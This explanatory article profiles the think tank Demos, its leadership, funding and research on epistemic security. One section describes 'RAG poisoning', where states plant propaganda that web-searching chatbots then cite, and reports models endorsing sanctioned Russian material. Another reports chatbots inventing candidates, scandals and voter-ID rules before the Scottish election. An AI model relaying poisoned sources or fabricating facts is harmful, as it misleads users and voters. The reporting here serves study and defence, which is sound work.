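# Demos: who leads the London think tank, and its research on technology and AI

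## Who has led Demos and its digital research

Demos is a think tank in London. The directory On Think Tanks says Martin Jacques and Geoff Mulgan founded it in 1993. Jacques had edited the magazine *Marxism Today*, and Mulgan later worked for Tony Blair in Downing Street. Demos is a charity and describes itself as cross-party. In practice, it tries to be heard by whichever party is in government. Since 2012 it has had a digital team, which began by sorting very large numbers of tweets and now works mostly on policy for AI, online platforms and elections.

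A British think tank has no power of its own, so it depends on ministers, MPs, civil servants and journalists to read its reports, call its staff to give evidence and sometimes hire them. In *Who Funds You?* (2023), the news site openDemocracy assessed which British think tanks had most influence by looking at how often other people mention their work and how many of their senior staff come from government.

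Tom Bentley succeeded Mulgan as director of Demos, followed by Catherine Fieschi, Richard Reeves, Kitty Ussher and David Goodhart. Ussher had been a Labour Treasury minister, and Reeves left in 2010 to advise Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat deputy prime minister. Before the May 2015 general election, Demos made Goodhart chair of a new advisory group and promoted its deputy director, Claudia Wood, to chief executive. In its press release, which appears in WiredGov's *Think Tanks*, Demos presented the change as a way to have more effect across the parties. The group's first members included Lord Falconer, a former Labour Lord Chancellor, and the philosopher Baroness O'Neill, who sits in the House of Lords without a party.

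### Polly Mackenzie and Polly Curtis

Polly Mackenzie took over in January 2018. She too came from Clegg's office, where she had been policy director from 2010 to 2015. She had since been the first chief executive of both the Women's Equality Party and the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a charity that works on the link between debt and mental illness. *Polly Mackenzie*, a profile by the London think tank IPPR, lists her concerns at Demos as democratic health, information environments and public sector reform. Her concern with information environments matters most for what came later, because it made the quality of public information a subject for the chief executive as well as the digital team.

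Her other theme was that policymakers should listen to the people their policies affect. During the pandemic she convened Renew Normal, which the Health Foundation's page *Polly MacKenzie* describes as a national conversation about how Britain should change after Covid. *The Social State*, one of her papers from the Demos years, calls in its subtitle for public services to move from the "transactional" to the "relational".

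Polly Curtis succeeded Mackenzie as chief executive in 2022, some time after the middle of March. Some accounts give 2021, but the University of the Arts London (UAL, 2022) still called Mackenzie chief executive of Demos on 14 March 2022, when it announced that she would become its chief social purpose officer in July. By the time of a think tank audit later that year, openDemocracy was quoting Curtis as chief executive. She may have held the post on a temporary basis at first, since Surf Wiki, which reproduces an old version of Demos's Wikipedia entry, lists her as interim chief executive.

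Curtis is a journalist, whereas most earlier leaders of Demos were political advisers or policy researchers, though Goodhart had founded a magazine, *Prospect*. She reported on health, social affairs and education for the Guardian, became its Whitehall editor and then its digital editor, and afterwards ran the newsroom at HuffPost UK. She was later a partner at Tortoise Media and managing director of PA Media, the national news agency. Her book about social services in England, *Behind Closed Doors*, came out in February 2022. NHS ConfedExpo's *Polly Curtis* lists it as a finalist for the Orwell Prize for political writing. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Polly Curtis*, a board member's biography, says she also served on the Cairncross Review, the government's inquiry into how to pay for high-quality news. It describes her longstanding interest in how the state's powers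 affect ordinary people and in news for those the media usually miss.

Demos's work under her reflects both interests. Her paper *The preventative shift* examines how public bodies can put prevention ahead of day-to-day spending. *Upgrading democracy* argues more broadly that a global "democratic emergency" threatens British politics and that the remedy is to rebuild the relationship between citizen and state. By October 2026 this had become the organisation's official mission. A Demos job advertisement from that month, *Associate Director (Digital Policy)*, divides the work into four "pillars": everyday democracy, public service reform, the citizen economy and resilient information ecosystems. The digital team is responsible for the last of these. Several of the team's recent papers are about news, including one on the future of the BBC and one on whether platforms should have to give public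 interest journalism a prominent place. Mackenzie had made information a priority before Curtis arrived, though Curtis's background as an editor may have influenced the focus on news.

The biggest organisational change of Curtis's time was the merger with Engage Britain on 1 November 2023. Engage Britain was a charity that brought together people who live with a problem and people whose job is to solve it, then campaigned for the answers they reached. It announced that its name would disappear on the day of the merger. Its chief executive, Miriam Levin, became Demos's director of participatory programming. Research Live's *Demos merges with Engage Britain* reported that the two organisations planned a participation programme before the next general election. Demos had long argued for public involvement in policy, and the merger brought in people who had run the whole process themselves.

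### The Centre for the Analysis of Social Media

The digital team started as the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media (CASM), which Demos set up with the University of Sussex in January 2012. Carl Miller, one of its founders, dates the idea to 2011. He told The SI Lab's *Intelligence People* that he and his colleagues had been watching the Arab Spring and the argument over how much social media had mattered to the protests. They came to think that social media would change both society and how researchers could study it.

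The second thought made CASM different from an ordinary policy team. The P2P Foundation Wiki's *Centre for the Analysis of Social Media* reproduces a passage in which Miller called for a new discipline, "social media science", which technologists and social scientists would have to build together. He presented it as continuing what Demos had always done. Its researchers had gone to hairdressers and even built an urban beach to hear what people thought, and he saw Twitter as another place to listen.

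Miller was research director and Jamie Bartlett was director. Bartlett worked on terrorism, radical politics and online movements, and reached a wide audience with *The Dark Net* (2014), a book about internet subcultures, and the BBC series *The Secrets of Silicon Valley*. Miller concentrated on method. The National College's *Carl Miller* credits him with more than 20 major studies, on subjects from electoral interference to cyber-crime, and lists fellowships at King's College London and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. The Carnegie Council's *Carl Miller* still listed him as research director of CASM when he appeared on a podcast in September 2023.

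The University of Sussex's Text Analytics Group, whose computer scientists study how software can process language, was the Sussex side of the partnership. The partners developed a program called Method 52. Martin Cooper, writing for BCS, the professional body for computing, said it was meant to bring social media analysis up to academic standards so that government would take the results seriously. BCS and Demos also built a visual dashboard to help politicians follow the findings. A separate company, CASM Technology, grew out of the same work. Oliver Marsh, who now leads Demos's work on information policy, was previously an analyst for both CASM Technology and Demos, according to Tech Policy Press's *Oliver Marsh*.

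### How software sorted the tweets

Method 52 addressed the problem of having too many tweets to read. A researcher studying how people talk about a politician, for example, can collect several hundred thousand in a week but read only a few thousand. A keyword search does not solve this, because the same word can be an insult in one tweet, a joke in another and a quotation in a third.

Machine learning offers a way round it. In outline, the researchers first choose search terms and collect every tweet that contains them. They read a sample and decide on categories, such as "abusive" and "not abusive". They then label a few hundred tweets by hand and set some aside as a test set. The program uses the remaining labelled tweets to estimate how often each word, or pair of words, occurs in each category, and from those frequencies it calculates the most probable category for a new tweet. Researchers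 can speed this up by next labelling the tweets whose predicted category is least certain, since these improve the program most. They then run the program on the test set and compare its labels with their own. If the match is good enough, they use the program to sort the whole collection; otherwise, they label more tweets or redraw the categories, because software will not learn a distinction on which two human readers disagree.

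A program that classifies 90% of tweets correctly may not be good enough to count abusive ones. Suppose that 100,000 tweets contain a certain word, that 5,000 of them are abusive, and that the program correctly classifies 90% of the abusive tweets and 90% of the harmless ones. It will find 4,500 of the abusive tweets, but it will also flag 9,500 of the 95,000 harmless ones. Only about a third of the 14,000 flagged tweets will be abusive, and the program's count will be nearly three times the true number.

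Researchers who know the error rates can correct the total. They subtract the false alarm rate (10%) from the share of tweets flagged (14%), then divide by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate (90% minus 10%). This gives the true figure, 5%. The correction cannot identify which of the 14,000 flagged tweets are abusive, and it fails if the test set does not resemble the full collection.

One of CASM's best-known studies, from May 2016, counted misogynistic abuse on Twitter. Over three weeks, the researchers collected tweets containing either of two common insults for women and used classifiers to separate aggressive uses from conversational ones. They counted about 10,000 aggressive tweets in the United Kingdom, aimed at some 6,500 people. Around half of the senders were women, which surprised many readers and could not have been learned from a few notorious examples. The total is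 less reliable because it depends on error rates of the sort just described. It also leaves out abuse that used neither word, so it does not measure misogyny on Twitter as a whole.

A deeper limit, which better software would not remove, is that people who post on Twitter are not a representative sample of the public. They differ from other people in age and political interest, and most tweets come from a small minority of accounts. A count of tweets therefore measures what people posted, which is useful for studying online abuse but much less useful for studying public opinion. It also leaves out people who read tweets but don't post.

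CASM used surveys as well as tweets, and surveys can reach people who never post. In one it commissioned for an October 2016 report on digital politics, 26% of adult social media users said that engagement on social media had made them more likely to vote. Demos's *Social media now playing a hugely consequential role in UK politics* (2016) reports that, in the same survey, 20% thought online platforms helped them to express their views and be heard, and 23% thought social media helped them understand the parties' positions before elections. These percentages are shares of social media users, not of all adults, and people who say they are more likely to vote may still not vote.

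The method also depended on data that a company could withdraw. In 2023 Twitter ended the free data access that much academic and charitable research had relied on.

### From CASM to Demos Digital

Alex Krasodomski, who also published as Krasodomski-Jones, succeeded the founders as director and stayed until 2022. Ellen Judson, previously a senior researcher, then led the work. Her subjects were already closer to regulation than to data science. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Ellen Judson*, they included privacy, anonymity and state-aligned disinformation against women, and she handled CASM's dealings with other civil society groups over the government's planned online harms law.

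Elizabeth Seger brought AI to the centre after she arrived in February 2024. She had a doctorate from Cambridge in the philosophy of science and technology, and had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI on how developers should release their most general models. Futurized's *Elizabeth Seger*, a podcast biography, calls her director of CASM, "Demos' digital policy research hub", while the AI Standards Hub's *Elizabeth Seger* calls her director of digital policy. Her programmes covered open-source AI, threats to public information, and ways to give more people control over AI. She has since moved to the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation.

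The team is now called Demos Digital, which suits it better than a name about social media analysis. Most of the papers that Demos recommended to applicants in October 2026 deal with other subjects, namely election law, AI chatbots, the BBC and information in a crisis. The team has still done some data work. Marsh and three co-authors wrote a 2023 study of how people talk about poverty online, and the team has examined how well Community Notes, the system by which users of X add corrections to posts, worked during riots.

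Hannah Perry led that study. She was initially interim director of Demos Digital and had become its director by October 2026. Tech Policy Press's *Hannah Perry* also credits her with launching the Epistemic Security Network, which campaigns to protect public information, in 2025, and with leading Waves, a trial of digital tools for public participation.

Marsh joined her as associate director for digital policy in November 2026. He was a founding member of the Rapid Response Unit, which countered disinformation from 10 Downing Street, and later led work on data transfers with the European Union at the department then responsible for digital policy. He then became head of technology research at AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation in Berlin, where he worked on the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. According to Demos's *Oliver Marsh* (2017), a staff page revised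 in November 2026, he also joined an advisory committee on online information at Ofcom, the communications regulator, in November 2026. The role gives Demos a colleague with close knowledge of the regulator, but it also means that he advises a body whose powers and duties his team writes about, which is relevant to readers of the team's papers on regulation.

The team is small for the range of subjects it covers. Marsh's job includes overseeing up to three junior colleagues and helping to raise money.

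### Who pays

Demos had an income of £1,780,475 in 2024 and spent £1,682,037, according to its entry in the Charity Commission's register. Donations and legacies came to £332 and investments to about £53,000. Nearly all the rest, £1.72 million, came under "charitable activities", meaning money a charity receives in connection with its work. So Demos has almost no income from small donors and depends on funders' support for individual projects. The register does not show how much of the £1.72 million came from foundations, public bodies or technology companies.

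360Giving's *Demos* lists 23 grants between October 2009 and November 2023. It draws on a database in which funders publish their own awards, and commissions from companies may not appear there.

The best outside check on Demos's openness about its funding is Who Funds You?, a project that grades British think tanks on how openly they name their funders. Demos received a B in the first round in June 2012 (Tax Research UK, 2012) and rose to an A in the 2022 audit, when Curtis said that openness and transparency were core values. By March 2024 it was back at B, according to the ratings that Linares (2022) keeps on openDemocracy's site. For an A, an organisation had to name every funder who gave £5,000 or more in the past year and state the amounts.

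A B is still a respectable grade. Policy Exchange and the Adam Smith Institute, both prominent on the right, got an E in the same list, and Who Funds You?'s *FAQs* advise caution only for grades of C and below. But the project relies on voluntary disclosure and cannot verify much of what organisations tell it. Who Funds You?'s *The Ratings* explains that since 2024 the project has lacked the resources to audit everyone and has concentrated on the most influential think tanks and those with the worst records. A grade may therefore be some years old. The grades also measure disclosure rather than independence, so a think tank funded entirely by one AI company could earn an A by disclosing it.

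Some of Demos's safeguards come from its status as a charity. Charity law forbids it to support a political party, and its registered purpose obliges it to publish its research findings. Independent accountants audit its books, and Demos's *Financial Statements* (2023) include reports from both the auditor and the trustees. Demos also publishes a policy on generative AI and a procedure for complaints from outsiders. An audit can establish that money was properly accounted for, but it is not designed to detect how funders shape a think tank's work by paying for research on some questions and not others. For research on AI, where the companies being studied are also rich potential sponsors, the most helpful disclosure would be the name of each report's funder and the amount it paid.

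## The case for epistemic security

Most of Demos Digital's recent work is based on the idea of epistemic (knowledge-related) security, which is a society's ability to produce, share and act on reliable information, even when others try to corrupt it. The idea concerns processes more than individual facts. A country can be epistemically secure while many of its people believe false things, as long as someone finds the errors and the corrections reach the public. If hardly anyone believes its newspapers, it can be insecure even when they are accurate.

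Elizabeth Seger had worked on epistemic security before she joined Demos. In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (2020), Seger, Avin and colleagues defined it as a society's ability to avert threats to the processes behind reliable information. They wrote in the first year of the Covid pandemic and tested their ideas on invented crises. They worried about "blunderers" as well as adversaries, since a well-meaning person who passes on a false cure also does harm. They also warned against fixing threats one at a time, because the threats interact. A platform that deletes a rumour may convince suspicious people that the authorities have something to hide.

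Demos published a first version of its own paper on epistemic security in November 2024, nine months after Seger joined, and a fuller version in February 2025. It launched the Epistemic Security Network the same year.

### The information supply chain

In its central metaphor, Demos compares information to manufactured goods moving through a supply chain. Some people produce information, others distribute it, and the public takes it in and decides what to believe. Its *Epistemic security 2029* (2025) names four weaknesses in this chain: weakened news organisations, the mass digitisation of communication, foreign influence and gaps in regulation.

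Reliable information is often produced late or not at all. After three girls were killed in Southport in July 2024, officials were slow to release information about the attacker. Seger (2026) argues in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* that invented stories about the attacker's identity filled the gap and fuelled the riots against Muslims and migrants that followed.

The spread of information now depends on platforms whose algorithms favour whatever holds attention. In Belfast in summer 2026, someone posted footage of a stabbing online. *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, describes how disinformation and calls to action then spread on social media, with help from Elon Musk and the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. The violence that followed temporarily drove some people from their homes.

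At the last stage, people have to judge the information they receive, which often comes from friends and is hard to check. In 2019 false rumours that Metro Bank was in trouble spread on WhatsApp, and customers withdrew their money although the bank was solvent. Seger notes that the rumours seemed more credible because the bank's share price really was falling.

Regulation is supposed to cover the whole chain, but the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on platforms, does little about manipulation as such. It makes foreign interference an offence that platforms must deal with, but applying this offence requires proof of a link to a foreign power. RUSI reports that a parliamentary committee called this high standard of proof a "loophole" for hostile states.

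### Asylum hotels in three places

Demos has tested the argument most fully on disputes over housing asylum seekers in hotels. *Fill the Void* (2026) studied Epping Forest, Dudley and Greater Manchester, which all had such disputes in 2025. The researchers ran 15 focus groups with 131 residents and interviewed 26 people with a local role, such as councillors, journalists and faith leaders. They also analysed about half a million posts from nine online channels, including Facebook, X and TikTok.

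The researchers found that residents had largely stopped trusting or using the local press, the council and their elected representatives for local information. When a dispute began, rumour, misinformation and hate speech spread instead. Local influencers became community spokespeople, and the volunteers who run Facebook groups decided what thousands of neighbours saw. Yet Demos says residents most wanted to hear from the institutions that had fallen silent.

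This is good evidence of how people in those places got their news. It is weaker evidence that poor information caused the clashes, because all three places had clashes. A useful comparison would have been a town where a hotel opened and nobody protested. If its residents also relied on similar Facebook groups and ignored their council, something else would have to explain the clashes.

Other research gives Demos partial support. IPPR ran focus groups in six other parts of England and concluded that tension came less from the presence of asylum seekers than from how officials had introduced the hotels. Residents had little say and little information, and rumours spread. On this account, better communication alone would not be enough, because residents also needed a say. The University of Bath's *Local asylum seekers or national debate* reports that the areas with the largest increases in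 asylum seekers between 2019 and 2024 became no more hostile to immigration than those with the smallest. That makes it harder to blame the clashes on the arrivals alone. But attitudes worsened across the whole country in those years, so national politics may matter more than council communication.

Demos's remedies are mostly local. The blog post *Filling local disinfo voids* (Cambridge Town Owl, 2026) lists among them a national fund for council communications, compulsory communications training for councillors and support for people who run Facebook groups. Before a crisis, councils would also map where their residents get information. Demos suggests starting in the 20 or so areas with the worst tensions. The most expensive idea is public investment in new online spaces, ranging from a £5–10 million challenge fund to a £300–500 million equity fund. Demos would also raise the Digital Services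 Tax on large technology companies from 2% to 4% and extend it to AI services.

### What Demos has asked for and what it has got

The 2025 paper made five recommendations. Demos wanted the government to analyse the threats afresh and to make clear who was responsible for dealing with them. It also wanted new regulation, and a media policy that would help information important to democracy reach people. The fifth recommendation covered elections, for which Demos wanted a way to call out suspected foreign influence, more protection for candidates and limits on political advertising.

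Parallel Parliament's *Defending Democracy Taskforce* (2025) records a written parliamentary question about whether the taskforce, a cross-departmental group set up in 2022, had assessed the paper's implications. The minister Dan Jarvis answered that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was a core member and was working to build information resilience.

In August 2026 Hannah Perry, Azzurra Moores and Flynn Devine published a successor for Demos, *Epistemic Security*. They review how the threats have changed and call on a new government to act on them quickly and across departments. The new paper adds dependence on foreign suppliers and "unaccountable corporate power" to the earlier paper's concern about foreign influence, and gives local information more prominence.

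Andy Burnham had by then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Perry (2026), in *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to Tackle Bots*, had already set out what Demos wanted from Burnham. Perry wanted the prime minister to chair the taskforce in person and publish a strategy for information resilience, and the government to plan for information crises as it does for other civil emergencies. Perry also called for changes to election law and for Ofcom to be able to enforce crisis protocols, which are plans for what a platform must do when false information threatens public safety.

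Burnham has partly settled who is responsible. In his first week he abolished DSIT and moved its work on online safety to the culture department, which now leads on "information resilience". RUSI welcomed this because DSIT had been courting investment from the same technology companies it was supposed to confront. In September Burnham told the United Nations that work had begun on a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state disinformation. Martin (2026) reported in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* that the Cabinet Office was leading the early work.

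The centre comes close to what Demos wanted in 2025, a way to call out foreign influence. Other organisations wanted something similar. RUSI proposed a new body to detect and respond to information threats, and *A system under strain* (2026), from the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called for a statutory Information Resilience Unit. It would be difficult to show that any one of them changed the government's mind.

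Most of the progress on news came under Starmer. Perry credited his government with investing in local news, planning to make trustworthy news more prominent on platforms and promising the BBC a permanent charter, but thought this was "never enough". The Local News Fund is worth £12 million, with no grant above £125,000, and Demos wants it to be larger, longer-lasting and more independent of government. The BBC's charter, which sets out its purposes and how it is run, currently expires about once a decade, and each renewal gives ministers leverage over the broadcaster. A permanent charter would reduce that leverage. Demos's plan, *Our BBC*, would also build public participation into how the BBC is governed, according to a summary by the website Smart Thinking, but a permanent charter alone would not achieve this.

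Other requests remain open. Crisis protocols that Ofcom can enforce need a change in the law, which neither the departmental reshuffle nor the new centre provides. Refusals are hard to identify because ministers usually leave out a think tank's idea rather than reject it in public. The higher Digital Services Tax may be an example, because Cambridge Town Owl did not think the Budget had included it.

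### Rehearsing a run on the banks

Part of the case for acting now comes from hypothetical crises. In *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, Seger (2026) reports on a project with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The project brought together 30 experts from industry, academia and government in September 2025. They wrote four crisis scenarios and mapped how citizens, hostile actors, platforms and officials would affect one another in each. They then added possible interventions to the maps and looked for those that helped in all four. The method included "red-teaming", in which participants take the attacker's side and look for weak points.

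One scenario is a run on the banks. Hostile states spend months spreading exaggerated but plausible stories about British banks. Thieves then take small sums from real accounts, and propagandists present the thefts as proof of a cover-up, so official reassurances no longer calm the public. Panic spreads through messaging apps and deepfakes of trusted financial figures. Banking systems slow down and fail as customers rush to move their money. One bank then needs emergency support from the Treasury, which the public takes as confirmation that the whole system is collapsing.

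The other scenarios were a chemical attack by the far right that deepfakes blame on a minority, a legal system that can no longer trust its digital records, and a foreign technology power that uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services. Seven areas for action came out of the exercise:

- local and regional news
- media literacy
- ways to verify where content comes from, such as digital signatures and watermarks
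- cybersecurity
- management of AI risks
- crisis protocols for platforms
- planning by government and regulators

Seger points to a real precedent for each step of the bank run, but that does not make the whole sequence likely. If each of the six steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the full crisis would occur once in 64 attempts. In the Metro Bank case, the sequence stopped early: some customers withdrew their money, but the bank survived. Seger replies that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during Covid and events much like the Southport riots. This supports the method, but judging it properly would require counting the scenarios that never came true. The workshops are most useful for finding weak points that several crises share. They do not show whether spending on media literacy would do more to prevent a bank run than an older remedy such as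 deposit insurance.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

Demos has also begun to study how propaganda can influence AI systems. Many chatbots now search the web and write their answers from the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anyone who can get a page into those search results can therefore influence the answer without touching the model. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine are concerned that states can do this using the techniques of generative engine optimisation (GEO), a growing industry that helps companies get their products mentioned by chatbots. They call the hostile version "RAG poisoning".

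Their test case was the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group now under EU and US sanctions, which was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. The researchers asked five models about 50 of the group's claims in three languages, according to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). The models treated the group's material as a legitimate part of the debate or endorsed it in 16.6% of responses, discussed the topic without warning users about the source in 30.9%, and rejected the claims in some way in 52%. Blocking the group's own website would not solve the problem, because the models cited its content through 437 different links (Miller, 2026, *AI Manipulation*).

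These percentages apply to people who ask about claims the group has already made, not to chatbot users in general. Miller calls the five models "frontier", but one was GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model that OpenAI says it never offered in ChatGPT and has since retired. Mistral also objected that the researchers had tested its raw model, not its finished product. The researchers did not find marketing companies working for hostile states, but Miller says the skills "could very easily be diverted" to that use.

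States can also influence models earlier, through the text developers train them on. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* found that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that cleaning up search results would address just part of the problem.

### Cause or symptom?

A critic can accept all this evidence and still think that Demos starts from the wrong cause. Perhaps people first lost trust in institutions that had let them down, and then became readier to believe falsehoods. Doctorow (2026) was not writing about Demos in *The actual epistemic crisis*, but calls AI's assault on reality "an opportunistic infection", which takes hold in a body that is already weak.

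Demos concedes much of this. Perry describes the recent riots as a symptom of lost faith in fairness, security and the state's ability to respond. Perry writes that digital platforms "are not the cause of this frustration" but are a "toxic catalyst".

The evidence fits that modest version better than a stronger one. In Southport, false stories about the attacker came before the violence and gave it a target. The claim that misinformation has produced the wider distrust of politics is much harder to support. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact in March 2026, 80% of adults were concerned about political misinformation, and 48% of those said it had affected their trust in political institutions. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and someone who already distrusts politicians may well blame misinformation for that distrust. Agreement among specialists doesn't settle the matter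 either. *Disinformation in practice* (Altay, 2026) surveyed 106 French practitioners and found that they mostly blamed platforms and amplification, not public demand. But their job is to fight disinformation, so they may be inclined to see the problem on the supply side.

The order of cause and effect matters for policy. If distrust came first, a council that posts more often may just give residents more to disbelieve. On national policy, the University of Bath's *A new Prime Minister, the same information ecosystem* similarly argues that piecemeal fixes will misfire unless the government also deals with collapsing trust.

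One guest report for Demos, *Verification, Deliberation, Accountability* (Higgins and Martin, 2025), avoids the choice by widening the concept. Higgins, who founded the investigative group Bellingcat, and Martin argue that democracy works only when people can see verification, deliberation and accountability happening and trust them. On this view, a government escaping accountability is itself a failure of epistemic security. That may be right, but it makes the term so broad that almost any political failure would count.

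### Security and free speech

The word "security" invites the use of state power, and critics can cite Britain's record. Hurfurt (2026), in *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, recalls that newspapers were accused of spreading disinformation during earlier counter-disinformation efforts and that the military monitored MPs. Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, called the new centre a "Ministry of Truth" within hours of Burnham's speech.

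Pryce (2026), in *It's the Networks, Stupid*, answers that Farage had no evidence, since nobody has yet settled the centre's scope or powers. That is true, but for the same reason nobody can promise that the centre will be harmless. Pryce would keep domestic speech outside its remit and put it under parliamentary scrutiny. The first safeguard may be hard to apply, because foreign campaigns work partly by amplifying what British people already say. The RUSI commentary, which Pryce co-wrote, quotes a government review that found the line between domestic and foreign "almost completely irrelevant" to the problem.

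The Ofcom committee that Oliver Marsh joined in November has given a more measured warning. In its October report, the Online Information Advisory Committee (2026) accepted that the threats are real but thought that overreaction might be a greater threat. It observed that misinformation, in plain language, means mistakes, which no open society can eliminate. Parliament has already drawn back once, when powers over "legal but harmful" content that it was considering in late 2022 were dropped from the bill that became the Online Safety Act.

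Demos's main answer is to propose measures that add information without removing any, such as local news funding, a more independent BBC and better council communications. Perry wants rules on the prominence of public interest news to come with "crucial democratic safeguards", and wants a cross-party coalition to back the whole strategy. Prominence rules would still disadvantage some publishers, because space at the top of a feed is limited and someone must decide which publishers qualify.

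Crisis protocols are harder to defend on these grounds. In the first hours after an attack, nobody can be sure which claims are false, and officials may be the slowest to find out. A protocol that slows the spread of unconfirmed reports would have held back some of the lies about Southport, but it could also hold back a witness's accurate account when people most need one.

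## The 2026 test of chatbots before the Scottish election

Chatbots can mislead voters even when nobody has planted false material for the chatbots to find. A language model that lacks a fact may make one up and present it as true, which AI researchers call hallucination. Demos tested how often this happens during an election campaign, as part of its work on epistemic security. *Electoral Hallucinations*, published in May 2026, covers five services on a single day before the Scottish Parliament election of 7 May.

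ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are general-purpose chatbots. Google AI Overviews are summaries that Google puts above some search results. The fifth service, Replika, is a companion app, which people use mainly for conversation and company.

### What the chatbots got wrong

On 27 March the researchers asked each service 75 questions about three real constituencies, according to Robinson in the newsletter article *A Scottish Post*. The article reports that 55.6% of the answers were entirely accurate, 25.3% were partly accurate but contained errors, and 8.75% were entirely inaccurate. The headline figure of 34.1% covers every answer with a factual error, so an answer with one wrong detail counts the same as one that is entirely inaccurate.

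Some of the errors could have stopped people from voting. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* quotes the report's list, which includes a wrong election date and wrong information about whether voters needed ID. Voters must show photo ID at a UK general election but not at a Scottish Parliament election. If a chatbot applies the general election rule to a Scottish election, a voter without a passport or driving licence may stay at home.

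Other errors concerned the candidates. The services invented one candidate, an expenses scandal and an allegation of nepotism. Voters can check the election date on an official website, but they have no official source for checking whether a scandal happened. Robinson also points out that chatbots answer in private. A candidate may never learn what a chatbot told a constituent, whereas fact-checkers can find a false post on Facebook.

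### Reconciling the figures

The blog post *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* puts the share of responses that were at least partly wrong at 44.4%, but the correct figure is 34.1%. The higher number appears to be 100% minus the 55.6% of answers that were entirely accurate. That subtraction counts as errors the roughly 10% of answers that were neither accurate nor inaccurate, which were probably refusals or replies that sidestepped the question. Among the answers that offered any information, the error rate was 38%.

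Robinson reports error rates of 56.4% for Replika, 46.2% for ChatGPT, 21.8% for Gemini and 8.97% for Grok, none of which can come from the stated total of 75 answers. For ChatGPT, 34 errors in 75 would be 45.3% and 35 would be 46.7%. All four rates fit 78 answers, which would mean 26 questions for each of three constituencies instead of 25. Demos may have added a question and kept the old total in its description, though this is a guess.

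Robinson gives no rate for AI Overviews, but the other percentages imply one. The overall results fit a total of 320 answers, and no other total between 312 and 390 reproduces them. Four services with 78 answers each account for 312, which leaves eight for AI Overviews. Working back from the percentages gives these counts:

| Service | Answers | With errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 78 | 44 | 56.4% |
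| ChatGPT | 78 | 36 | 46.2% |
| Gemini | 78 | 17 | 21.8% |
| Grok | 78 | 7 | 8.97% |
| Google AI Overviews | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| All | 320 | 109 | 34.1% |

If this is right, the test provides almost no evidence about AI Overviews. Google decides search by search whether to show one, so most of the questions may have produced no overview. This is unfortunate because a voter can come across an overview without choosing to use AI.

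### How much one day can show

The separate rates for each service are more informative than the 34.1% average, which combines an odd mixture of services. Replika gave 44 of the 109 faulty answers, but few people would ask it when the election is. Excluding it lowers the average to about 27%. Weighting the services by number of users would instead raise the average, because ChatGPT has far more users than Grok and made many more mistakes.

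Even these figures are rough. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is too wide to be explained by chance, but with 78 answers, ChatGPT's true error rate on such questions could plausibly be from 35% to 57%. The uncertainty is greater still because all the questions concerned three constituencies, and one gap in a model's knowledge of a candidate could cause several wrong answers. A low error rate can also reflect caution, since a service that declines a question can't get it wrong. In 2024 Google had restricted Gemini's answers about elections, and if some of those restrictions remained, they would make Gemini look more accurate than it was.

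Chatbots often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and a test on one day cannot measure that variation. The researchers also ran the test almost six weeks before polling day, when there was less information online about local candidates than there would be in the final week. They used the free versions, which is reasonable for a study of ordinary voters but may understate what the paid versions could do. The companies have since replaced the models they ran in March, so the rates describe the older models.

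A second test suggests that the problem persisted until shortly before the vote. BBC Wales gave six chatbots fictional voter profiles a few days before the Welsh election, which was also held on 7 May. Robinson reports that the chatbots put voters in the wrong constituencies, left out real candidates and named people who were not standing. Gemini suggested a member of the Welsh parliament who had died in 2025. Robinson says the results matched the Scottish ones "almost exactly", but this applies only to the kinds of mistake, not their frequency, because the two tests asked different things.

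Demos did not compare the chatbots with other sources of information. Someone who put the same questions to an ordinary search engine, or to a neighbour, would also have got some wrong answers. Without knowing how many, we cannot tell whether chatbots leave voters worse informed than they would otherwise be.

### From wrong answers to wrong beliefs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's research body on AI risks, did make such a comparison. For *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, it surveyed people's use of AI around the 2024 general election, then ran randomised trials in which some participants researched political issues with a chatbot and others with a search engine. Both groups' knowledge improved by about the same amount, and the chatbot users did not end up believing more falsehoods. AISI concluded that the worry about chatbots misinforming voters "may be somewhat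 exaggerated".

AISI's trials are the strongest evidence against alarm, because they measured what people believed afterwards and not just what they read. But they do not contradict Demos's findings. AISI asked about major issues, on which models have a lot of text to learn from, while Demos asked about three constituencies, where a model may have seen little about the candidates. A chatbot could explain the parties' immigration policies well and still invent a candidate in a Scottish seat. AISI's trials also used older models, so their results are dated, as Demos's are.

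### What voters reported

The harm from wrong answers also depends on how many people ask, so Demos commissioned a poll. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* describes an online survey of 2,005 UK adults, conducted between 30 April and 6 May 2026 and weighted to match the population, with extra respondents in Scotland and Wales. One in five had used a chatbot or an AI search tool for election information, which Demos estimates is equivalent to more than 10 million people. Almost half (47%) worried that chatbots would share inaccurate election information, and 49% did not trust chatbots for election information, the same share as for social media.

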